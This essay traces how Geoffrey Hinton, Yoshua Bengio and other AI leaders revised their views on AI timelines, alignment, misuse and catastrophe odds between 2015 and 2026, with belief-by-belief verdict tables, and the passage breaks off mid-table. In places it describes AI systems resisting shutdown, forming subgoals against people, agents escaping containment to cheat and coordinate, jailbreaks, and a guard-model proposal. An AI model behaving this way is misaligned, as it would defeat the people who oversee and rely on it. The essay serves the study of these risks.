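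Hinton's worry about employers replacing workers while profits soared did not change much between 2023 and 2025. On PBS in May 2023, he said of this problem, "That's not A.I.'s fault, that's how we organize society." In 2025 he said, "That's not AI's fault. That is the capitalist system." Even well-informed accounts can get his 2023 views wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, quoted the 2025 remark as evidence that Hinton's concern had "evolved" into something more structural, after being framed largely around bad actors and the loss of control in 2023.

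### Had he ignored the danger or changed his mind about it?

Hinton's remark that he had always "kind of ignored" the existential threat is hard to reconcile with his 2015 statement that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, which shows he had already noticed the problem. He used the example of a baby and its mother in both years. In 2023 he told Lazarus that it was the only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that the mother is "wired" so that she can't bear the baby's crying.

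One explanation is that "ignored" was the right word, since people can ignore a danger they believe in, particularly a remote one. Hinton told Lazarus that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked certain, while the risks "were a long way off and not certain". On this account, he had long thought that people would struggle to control a superior AI, and this belief began to matter to him when he moved his estimate of its arrival from 2070 to perhaps 2030. His timelines would have changed first, and the risk would then have become more salient to him. Lazarus's report that Hinton hadn't been able to sleep for months suggests that it did become more salient.

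"Now I think there's a significant chance of that" reports a belief, however, and implies that Hinton used to think the chance was small. This doesn't necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic about control. Someone who expects no AI before 2070 must put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2045 near zero, even if he thinks control would be hopeless. Expecting AI sooner is enough to make that chance significant.

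Hinton may also have changed his mind about how bad losing control would be. Although his two illustrations are similar, he was talking about control in 2015 and extinction in 2023. Parents control their children and usually take good care of them, so the comparison he made at the Royal Society in 2015 is compatible with a fairly comfortable future. By 2023 he was saying that a better form of intelligence would "replace us". He argued that if several AI systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself wins, and being nice to people may not help it do so. He may equally have believed this in 2015 and been interrupted by drinks before he could say so, and nothing from that year settles the question.

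Hinton's 2023 statements about how hard AI would be to control are no bleaker than his baseline. He told PBS that it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic, and that the companies developing AI should run many small experiments to learn how to keep control of it, "if that's possible". U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* quotes him hoping that people might keep smarter machines benevolent, and adding, "But maybe not." In November 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quoted him as saying that "nobody knows the answer" to how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting control. He doesn't say in any of these remarks that his view had changed.

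Suppose a coder starts with a 30 percent probability that Hinton came to think AI was much harder to control between 2015 and 2023. The coder estimates a 50 percent chance that he would have made the 2015 remark if his view stayed the same, and a 15 percent chance if he came to find control hard only later. The remark lowers the probability of a change to about 11 percent. These inputs are guesses, and a casual remark should be read with caution, but the guesses would have to be quite different to make a change likely.

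His departure from Google complicates the comparison between March and May. In about five weeks he went from "not inconceivable" to "a significant chance". He might have become more worried, since the argument about copies was fresh in his mind, or he might have felt freer to speak. He told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself to some extent. But when PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really." That suggests that leaving affected his tone more than his message. His departure also can't explain the difference from 2015, because he already worked at Google then.

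### What he has said since

Hinton has gone on giving forecasts, and converting them into calendar dates makes them easier to compare.

| When he said it | Forecast | As a date |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
| March 2023 | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| 2024 | 50 percent within 20 years | Even odds by 2044 |
| August 2025 | A few years, or more than 20 | From the late 2020s to after 2045 |
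| September 2026 | Perhaps 10 years or less | By about 2036 |

The 2024 figure comes from Hinton's Romanes Lecture at Oxford. Even odds within 20 years is, if anything, less confident than "5 to 20 years", although Analytics India Magazine presented it as a further change brought on by faster progress. In the same sentence of the lecture, Hinton said that AI would probably be *much* smarter than people within a hundred years. He was treating when AI would surpass people and how far it would surpass them as separate questions, which he seldom did in 2023.

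MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025) reports the 2025 forecast, which Hinton made at a conference in Las Vegas. Fortune reported that he had already told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he expected and that human-level systems could arrive in ten years or less. The most recent figure in the table comes from the BBC's *Newsnight*, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Hinton said there that his forecast had gone from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, to perhaps 10 or less, although his 2023 estimate was actually 5 to 20. The article also treats these figures as the time in which a catastrophe might happen, which may not be the same as the time until AI overtakes people. With these reservations, he seems to have shortened his timeline twice, by a great deal before May 2023 and by less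 in the last year or two.

His probabilities of catastrophe are harder to use. The highest is the 50 percent he gave Lazarus in May 2023. He said he didn't want to offer a number, and when Lazarus pressed him he cited, "in a very sloppy way", a principle he credited to Pascal, that if you have two alternatives and very little understanding, you should say 50 percent. This rule would give 50 percent for any poorly understood question with two alternatives, and the result depends on how someone divides up the alternatives. If Lazarus had offered three outcomes (extinction, survival under the control of machines, and survival in charge), the same rule would have given extinction 33 percent.

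Hinton settled on a lower figure in about late 2023. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), another Phoenix article, he said that year that AI had about a 10 percent chance of having catastrophic consequences for humanity, and he raised the figure a year later. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported it as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within 30 years. The rise may not be an update, because catastrophe and extinction are different outcomes and the article gives no time limit for the first figure.

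In autumn 2026 Hinton explained why he gave these numbers. On *Newsnight* he said that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody knew how to make a proper one. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview, summarised in the second Phoenix article, that he wasn't predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. If someone told you that a car had a 10 percent chance of overturning, he said, you wouldn't get in. His move from 10 percent to 10 or 20 is therefore weak evidence of a change in his other beliefs, because by his own account he chose the number to convey seriousness and didn't derive it from estimates of timing, control and misuse.

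On alignment, Hinton argued in August 2025 that people should give advanced AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care for and protect them, as Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* describes. He had already used the example of a mother and baby at the Royal Society in 2015 and in his 2023 conversation with Lazarus. Both times he presented it as an exception that showed how rarely the weaker mind gets its way, whereas in 2025 he recommended it as a model for designing AI.

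Hinton may have come to believe that alignment is less difficult. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that people should make AI systems that care about them, and that "we can still do that", though hardly anyone was putting much effort into it. A profile by CEOInterviews, a site that compiles executives' public statements, describes him as more optimistic about designing such systems than he was a year or two earlier. A compiled profile is weak evidence, but it agrees with the New York talk. He could also have this hope and still think the problem is very hard, since he had already allowed in 2023 that benevolent machines might be possible.

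Hinton is still alarmed, and he has become more explicit about the difference between misuse and loss of control. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted him in September saying that even without a bad actor, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This repeats his EmTech argument but now explicitly excludes bad actors. In November he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto about alignment and the shrinking time available to solve it, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. The same month he warned of "alien beings" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He had told Lazarus in 2023 that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because they spoke such good English.

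His expressions of regret are a poor guide to what he changed his mind about. On 1 May 2023 the Times reported that a part of him regretted his life's work, and on the same day he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." In November 2026 he said that people might have been better off never developing AI (TechRadar, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*). Since he gave two different answers within hours in 2023, the difference between 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence that his views changed.

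### Verdict on each belief

The verdicts below cover the period from 2015 to May 2023, and the confidence is in the verdict as worded.

| Belief | Baseline | Evidence from 2023 | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "No sooner than 2070" (2015) | "I no longer think that", of 30 to 50 years or longer; new range of 5 to 20 years | Changed: much sooner | High |
| Capability ceiling | Assumed in 2015 that AI would surpass people; recalled in 2023 having thought brains better than digital networks | "Suddenly switched my views"; copies that share what they learn | Changed: higher for existing kinds of AI; amount unknown | Moderate to high |
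| Alignment difficulty | Poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones (2015) | Same illustration of mother and baby; subgoals; "maybe not" | Already held; no sign that he found it harder | Moderate |
| Ease of misuse | Governments will use AI to terrorise people (2015) | Bad actors, Putin, easy access to tools for making fakes | Fear of misuse by states already held; ease for others unknown | Moderate for states |
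| Overall risk estimate | No figure; recalled having ignored the threat of extinction | "A significant chance" | Rose, and the shorter timeline could explain most of it | High for the rise, moderate for the cause |
| Salience of loss of control | Raised in 2015 only when a journalist asked | Months without sleep; "the main thing I'm talking about" | Rose sharply | High |

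## What did Yoshua Bengio change his mind about?

Between April and August 2023, Bengio wrote about how he had changed his mind, often giving his old and new forecasts side by side. For Hinton, readers have to piece the change together from interviews. Nearly everything Bengio wrote about his earlier beliefs came from memory, but he had also argued publicly about loss of control in 2019, so readers can check some of his memories against what he said then.

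### The baseline from 2019

On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun started an online debate by sharing an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people greatly overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover. The debate turned to instrumental convergence, the argument that gaining control helps with almost any goal, which Hinton would use at EmTech in 2023. Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off and it can disable that person first, doing so is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee, even if the robot has no survival instinct or hatred of people.

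When Bengio asked LeCun for his answer, LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a powerful machine without safeguards, and that they could correct its objectives when problems appeared.

Bengio spent much of the debate summarising the two sides, but he also gave his own opinions. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle misalignment. "It's not clear we can for sure," he wrote, though he found it reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with humanity's existence. He did not completely rule out AI becoming clever enough to defeat people's attempts to give it safe goals, "although probably not in the near future".

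He also brought up misuse without prompting. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly, or out of greed for power, and unleash dangerous AI. He said this was a serious concern even without superintelligent AI.

In 2019 Bengio already regarded alignment as unsolved, thought AI might eventually outwit people, and worried about misuse. He gave no date for human-level AI and didn't say how much skill or money a person would need to misuse AI.

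In his August 2023 essay, Bengio remembered 2019 in much the same way. That year he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about misalignment. He still believed that AI research was good for society on balance, and that a few adjustments would be enough, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought existential dangers would matter only in a distant future, and he assumed that AI would by then work so differently that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

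In the essay, Bengio recalled "somehow looking the other way" about the possibility of misuse, but in 2019 he had raised that possibility himself in front of his colleagues. He may have meant only that the worry never affected his choice of research, which would fit the rest of the essay. If not, he remembered himself as more complacent than he was.

### What he said from April to August 2023

In April 2023, Bengio's *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* explained why he had signed the pause letter. He cited "an unexpected acceleration" and said that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier and that his opinion on these topics had changed. This is good evidence about his timeline because he reported the change himself and attributed it to the pace of progress.

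It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because he was not yet fully engaging with that subject. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought the likely danger was what people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, could do with such tools in the coming years. He also disagreed with many "long-termist" writings, which give great weight to the distant future. He argued that risks became more uncertain the further off they were, while harm to people alive today was much more tangible.

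Bengio again put misuse first when he spoke to the Associated Press on 3 May. "My main concern is how they can be exploited for nefarious purposes", he said of the latest language models, which he had just described as able to pass for human in conversation. He was ranking the dangers of existing chatbots, so the remark doesn't show that he thought misuse would also be the greater danger from superhuman AI. In the same interview he said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, and he called both the short-term and the long-term dangers very serious.

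*How Rogue AIs may Arise* came out less than three weeks later and dealt mainly with loss of control. Bengio argued that brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build a machine that learns as well as a brain, and that this machine would surpass people because computers have advantages that brains lack. He added that engineers already knew how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent AI that does so, and it might do catastrophic harm unless its goals strictly included human well-being. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions didn't make clear what counted as harm. Bengio claimed only that people could build such an AI, without predicting that they would.

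He discussed genocidal humans before accidents in that essay, but he explained that deliberate misuse was the simplest scenario to understand. The order is therefore little evidence of what worried him most.

In the June FAQ, Bengio answered an imagined opponent who said that people should largely ignore extinction because it was so uncertain. He had made a milder version of this argument himself in April. He now replied that "unlikely" and "uncertain" are different, and that if a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, people should try to clarify the details before dismissing it. He may have changed his mind between April and June about how much weight to give such risks. It is also possible that in April he was correcting people who cared too much about the distant future, and in June people who cared too little.

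In the July testimony, Bengio listed misuse first among his scenarios and loss of control third. The order may partly reflect timing, since he told the senators that misuse was already possible with present systems and that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

### How far his timeline moved

Bengio described his old forecast several times in 2023, and he gave ranges when he did so in writing. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that most AI researchers had expected it to take another 10 or 20 years to build systems as competent as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and perhaps 50 to reach human-level intelligence. "Our horizon for risk just got much shorter," he added.

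| When | What he was forecasting | Earlier view | View in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, FAQ | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, with 95 percent confidence |
| July, summary of the testimony | Human-level AI | "decades or even centuries" | Within two decades, possibly a few years |
| July, body of the testimony | Human-level AI | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
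| August, essay | Human-level AI | "decades to centuries" | 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence |

The upper end of Bengio's old range varies from one century to several, even within the testimony. This hardly affects the verdict, because every version of the old range starts at about 20 years, where the new range ends. The geometric mean, which suits ranges this wide, is about 45 years for 20 to 100 years and 10 years for 5 to 20 years. By this measure, his central estimate fell by a factor of four or five. If the old range were 20 to 200 years, its geometric mean would be about 63 years and the factor would be about six.

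The drop from 95 to 90 percent doubles the chance that AI arrives outside the range, but Bengio may not have become less sure, because the June forecast was for superhuman AI and the August one was for human-level AI. Human-level AI can't arrive later than superhuman AI, so it should have a better chance of arriving within five years. Suppose that in June he gave superhuman AI a 2.5 percent chance of arriving in under five years and a 2.5 percent chance of taking more than twenty. If he gave human-level AI a 7.5 percent chance of arriving in under five years and the same 2.5 percent chance of taking more than twenty, he would get August's 90 percent without changing his mind. More likely, he just picked a round number each time.

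All four old ranges are one person's recollections, so their agreement adds little evidence. The 2019 debate supports them only loosely, since "probably not in the near future" would fit almost any of them.

His reasons for the change also concern timing. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, which suggested it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, though he thought its makers had probably changed little besides computing power, data and training time. Bengio had also been working for more than two years on a way to give large neural networks deliberate reasoning, and he told the Senate that this work led him to think a breakthrough could be close. According to his testimony, Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

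A shorter timeline alone was not enough to make someone afraid. Bengio told the senators that LeCun had also shortened his forecast, yet Pringle (2023) reported in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* that LeCun was still rejecting calls to slow AI research. The two men had already disagreed in 2019 about how safely people would build powerful machines, which probably helps explain why similar forecasts worried Bengio so much more than LeCun.

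### Cheap misuse

In the August essay, Bengio described another change of mind, partly separate from the one about dates. During the winter and spring he realised that language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about people and society, which bad actors could one day exploit. He considered it crucial that people could redirect a finished model with new instructions or with fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). Someone could turn an apparently harmless system into a malicious one at almost no cost, with little data and less skill than before.

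His belief that AI would be easy to misuse would have given him a reason to worry even if human-level AI were still a century away. Before 2023, he wrote, it had "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some code should not be available to everyone. He was already worried about reckless people in 2019, so what changed was his view of how little they would need to cause harm. As evidence, he said in the testimony that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

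### Was alignment harder, or had he not looked?

In the same essay, Bengio wrote that further reading about AI safety had convinced him that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", a point he considered crucial. He may have previously thought alignment was fairly easy, or he may not have had a considered view.

Much of what Bengio wrote suggests that he hadn't looked closely at the risks. He was glad that others studied AI safety and content to carry on with his own work, and he admitted paying too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI. In an open letter to AI researchers, which the news site Transformer published in October 2026, Bengio (2026) recalled telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that "others would necessarily find fixes" in time.

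But Bengio had considered the question at least once, in 2019. His answer then, "It's not clear we can for sure", is close to his 2023 statement that "we do not yet know how", so he did not need the later reading to learn that alignment was unsolved. Between 2019 and 2023, he stopped expecting somebody to solve it before it mattered. His shorter timeline alone could explain this change, since it left researchers less time to find a solution.

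Some of his remarks suggest that he had also come to see the problem itself as harder, regardless of how long people have to solve it. In the FAQ he wrote that over a decade of research on alignment and related subjects had produced "not much in terms of reassuring results", and he mentioned arguments that people may never come close to specifying goals perfectly. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* he pointed out that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. But he didn't say that he had once judged the problem differently.

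Bengio had become more hopeful in one respect. He used to agree with people who said that safety research should wait until researchers knew what advanced AI would look like. By June he thought language models had given them "pretty good clues", so they could start work.

Bengio didn't say what chance he would have given researchers, in either year, of solving alignment if they had 50 years to do it. The safest conclusion is that he already thought alignment was unsolved and may have come to think it was harder to solve.

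The danger certainly became more salient to Bengio. In August he wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild, and that before 2023 such fears "did not have a stronghold on my conscious mind".

Bengio probably also became more confident that AI could surpass human intelligence. In 2019 he had only declined to rule out AI that could outwit people. In August 2023 he wrote that superhuman AI would follow "automatically" from the principles of human-level intelligence, and he credited Hinton with explaining this well. It's unclear from this whether Hinton had persuaded him or had just explained well what Bengio already believed.

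### The BBC headline

On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He began the August essay by calling this "a statement I never made". He said he had told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging for people inside the field, especially those who, like him, had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity.

Pringle, writing for Fortune on the same day as the headline, quoted the BBC interview differently. She followed Bengio's remark about the emotional challenge with "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going".

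Both accounts could be accurate if Bengio was denying the headline as a whole. In Pringle's quotation he doesn't say that his life's work made him feel lost, and he hedges with "you could say". But a reader of his denial would assume that he had never used the word "lost". He may have forgotten saying it, or the quotation may have been wrong. Pringle took it from the BBC, so the Fortune article doesn't independently confirm it. A recording would show whether he used the word.

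Bengio's correction concerns a feeling and its supposed cause. He did not withdraw anything he had said about timelines, misuse or control. He confirmed that he had been changing his mind about something "very personal", namely whether racing towards human-level AI was compatible with his values. He could have reached that judgement from any of the four beliefs.

A newsletter item, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, went further than the headline and reported that AI's potential for misuse had left him feeling lost. In an August essay, he did mention that people can use AI for good or bad, so the report had some basis, but he also worried about losing control of AI. A coder should probably discard the word "lost" because it doesn't identify a belief. His denial doesn't suggest that he was less worried than he had seemed.

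### The idea behind his later optimism

In January 2026, Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He recalled that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". He credited his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, for the change.

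He explained the research in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). Companies first train a model to imitate what people write, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both stages give the model goals that nobody chose. By imitating people, it can pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and the rewards teach it to get good feedback, which isn't always the same as doing what people want.

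He would instead train a model, which he calls Scientist AI, to estimate what is true. It could learn from mostly the same text, but its developers would label established facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements, separately from things people said. If the text includes many people saying that the Earth is flat, the model has to explain why they say so, and the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. The result would be a predictor with no goals, like a weather model.

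The predictor would first be used as a guard on other AI systems, estimating the probability that an action would cause harm before a system took it. The operators' software could block the action if that probability was too high. LawZero has since produced a formal safety case for this use, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

In the June 2023 FAQ, Bengio already described the basic idea of a tool that would only try to understand the world and answer questions with truthful probabilities. He added that "nobody knows how to reliably achieve this yet". He later recalled having no notion of a fix, but that can be true only of the first months of 2023.

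Since then he has become much more confident that the idea will work. On the podcast he attributed this mostly to about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions under which the chance of the AI doing harm of its own accord would be vanishingly small.

In 2023 he was confident in the method only for systems that answer questions and have no goals. By April 2026 he also believed he could build a capable agent from the predictor with the same guarantees. The agent would choose actions by estimating how likely each one was to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe.

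This is good evidence that he now finds alignment easier. He reported and explained the change himself, and his 2023 FAQ provides a dated baseline. However, he leads an organisation that needs staff and money, which gives him a reason to sound confident. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He also admitted to Goldman that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risks share his confidence. Critics of the approach doubt that it would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

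### Have his timeline and alignment beliefs moved apart?

In 2023 Bengio expected powerful AI sooner than he had before and saw no way to control it. He has since found what he considers a way to control it, which reduces his worry, but he has given no sign of a longer timeline, and that still adds to his worry. He told Fortune (2025) that major risks from AI models could appear in five to ten years (about 2030 to 2035), and possibly sooner. That forecast isn't directly comparable with his 2023 range of 2028 to 2043, which was for human-level AI.

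In his October 2026 letter, Bengio wrote that he had "never been more confident" that people were on a path to AI that stays under human control. He also called for a slowdown and urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. His statements in the headlines sounded more pessimistic. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI, and in November he said, "We're racing towards huge dangers," which became the title of a CBS News interview.

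These statements are consistent because his optimism is about a different way of training AI. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio discussed recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. He thought such behaviour could keep getting worse as AI became more capable, unless developers changed the principles they use to train the most advanced models. He thus seems to think alignment is very hard with current methods but achievable with his own, a distinction that will be lost if a coder gives him a single entry for alignment difficulty.

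His standard for acceptable risk has also become stricter, or at least more explicit. In 2019 he described the disagreement over a 99.9 percent chance of success without taking a side. In 2025 he told Fortune that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, and in his October 2026 letter he wrote that no level of risk is acceptable. With a standard this strict, he could continue to sound alarmed even if his estimate of the risk fell.

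On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control. He explained that he now saw a way to avoid loss of control, at least when nobody wants it to happen. His ranking of the two dangers therefore changed at least partly because he had become less afraid of losing control. He also said that AI was becoming very good at persuasion, so he may have come to think misuse is easier as well.

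The timeline still matters to him because it sets a deadline for his work. He told Goldman that he was increasingly confident of finishing it "in a reasonable number of years", perhaps soon enough to have an effect before misaligned systems become too powerful. In October he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people.

### Verdict on each belief

The verdicts below cover the period from 2019 to August 2023, before his later optimism about alignment.

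| Belief | Baseline | Evidence from 2023 | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | "Probably not in the near future" (2019); recalled 20 to 100 years or longer | "Unexpected acceleration"; new range of 5 to 20 years | Changed: much sooner | High |
| Capability ceiling | Would not rule out AI that outwits people (2019) | Superhuman AI would follow "automatically" from the principles of human-level intelligence | Possibility already accepted; probably held more firmly | Low to moderate |
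| Alignment difficulty | "Not clear we can for sure", but reasonable to expect a solution in the future (2019) | No known way to control an AI agent; few reassuring results from research | Already thought unsolved; may have come to seem harder, but the shorter timeline could explain most of his loss of confidence | Moderate |
| Ease of misuse | One reckless person could unleash dangerous AI (2019); nothing on cost or skill | Fine-tuning at almost no cost; less skill needed | Changed: easier | Moderate to high |
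| Overall risk estimate | No figure; recalled thinking that AI research was on a good course | Catastrophic outcomes possible within a few years | Rose, because of the shorter timeline and easier misuse | High for the rise, moderate for the causes |
| Salience of loss of control | Discussed in 2019; recalled understanding the argument without feeling its force | Frequent thoughts of his grandchild; essays and testimony on the subject | Rose sharply | High |

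## How much can be recovered for other experts who spoke out in 2023?

Hinton and Bengio were unusual in explaining at length how their views had changed. Most others who spoke out in 2023 were answering questions about the future, and few interviewers asked them what they used to believe. A coder can still recover something from these records, but how much varies widely by person.

### A worst case and a nearer worry

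In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions at an event held by the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. An audience member asked for his best and worst cases for AI. According to the transcript in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", then said he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case in the short term".

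When asked for the worst case, Altman named the end of humanity. He named accidental misuse as a nearer worry, and he didn't say how likely he thought either was. PC Gamer's headline, *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, combined the two remarks and presented misuse as the cause of the catastrophe, which Altman hadn't said.

"Accidental misuse" is also hard to code, because misuse is normally deliberate. Altman started to explain ("where someone gets a super powerful"), broke off, and said that it wasn't as if the AI would wake up and decide to be evil. He may have been thinking of a careless person who gives a powerful system a badly chosen instruction, which has more to do with alignment than with crime. This reading fits a later interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Cowen, 2025). According to its introduction,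 Altman worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover.

The StrictlyVC interview contains few signs that Altman had changed his mind. ChatGPT, which impressed Bengio so much, hadn't surprised Altman, and he was puzzled that it surprised anyone, because the underlying model had been available to developers for about ten months. The interviewer recalled that he had told her three years earlier what was coming, and that people had thought he was exaggerating. When she asked how far away human-level AI was, he didn't give a date, but he thought the world was heading for a short timeline with a gradual takeoff. He had probably believed for years that powerful AI would arrive fairly soon.

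He explicitly reported one change of mind, about society. COVID had shown him that people can adapt to massive changes faster than he would have thought. In the same answer that produced the "lights out" headline, he also said that progress in AI's capabilities had "surprisingly" made systems safer. That one word is weak evidence that he had come to find alignment easier.

Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, a line Fortune (2023) repeated in June. The idea of extinction was not new to him, but he named no cause, so the joke can't serve as a baseline for any of the four beliefs.

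### Risks sorted by date

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the Senate a much more orderly account on 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, already existed or were about to. In two to three years, people might be able to use AI's scientific capabilities to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biological weapons. In the long term, AI systems that act on their own might become hard to control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

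Amodei said he spent most of his testimony on the medium term because long-term risks are abstract and distant, which makes them hard to write policy for, and because governments might best approach them by practising on nearer ones. His emphasis therefore doesn't show that misuse was his greatest fear. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted him telling the senators that the medium term had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", so he was ranking the dangers partly by how soon they might arrive. His categories also separate misuse from loss of control only roughly, since he noted that people could misuse the highly autonomous systems of the long term too.

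In August, Amodei discussed misuse and misalignment with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected misuse to become a serious danger first, with alignment problems perhaps following soon after. When Patel asked which would be the bigger problem in 30 years, Amodei said he was worried about both, and that anyone who fears misalignment should also fear misuse. He reasoned that if a model could take over the world by itself, a small group that controlled it could use it to do the same. He added that someone who thought alignment was unsolvable might not worry about misuse, because everyone would be dead anyway, but that this was "not my position at all". A coder can record that he thought alignment was solvable in 2023, but we don't know whether he had once thought it easier or harder.

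His timeline probably changed little in 2023. He told the senators that in 2018 he had been one of the first to document the smooth improvement of AI systems, and that he had seen the trend hold many times since. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together these give 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or somewhere between 30-fold and 8,000-fold over his two to three years. To illustrate the trend, he mentioned that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI could tell a good joke. Hinton, by contrast, had been shocked when a model could explain one.

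Amodei's belief about how easily AI could be misused is the one most likely to have changed. Anthropic had just spent six months with biosecurity experts, studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that aren't in textbooks or on Google. They found that existing systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from that result when he warned about the next two to three years. He wrote that Anthropic introduced safeguards "after discovering this risk", which implies that he learned something. But a company that commissions such a study already suspects a risk, and he didn't say what he had expected beforehand.

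### Percentages without a definition

Amodei also gave several overall estimates. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that on 10 July he said there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that things would go wrong. In October he gave the investor Logan Bartlett a wider range, putting the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" between 10 and 25 percent (Bartlett, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*; quoted in Newcomer, 2023, *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*).

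As worded, that range covers misuse and loss of control together, with no separate figure for either. The highest figure rose from 20 to 25 percent between July and October, but the description of the outcome also changed.

He has since given a single number. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when its interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", his probability that AI ends in disaster, he said he hated the term but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really well. These add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably speaking loosely. The 25 percent figure was also the top of his 2023 range, so it is poor evidence that his estimate rose. A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed it beside Hinton's and Elon Musk's estimates of the risk of human extinction,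 although "really, really badly" could cover much more than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship.

None of these percentages shows how capable Amodei expects AI to become. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described an AI that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Percentages with a definition

Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, gave separate estimates for different outcomes. In April 2023 he told the Bankless podcast that there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) reported this in an article that opened with a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario", so a reader could easily have taken 50 percent as his probability of takeover. People misread his podcast numbers, and he wrote a short post that month to clear up the confusion.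 *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his numbers and diagrams them.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
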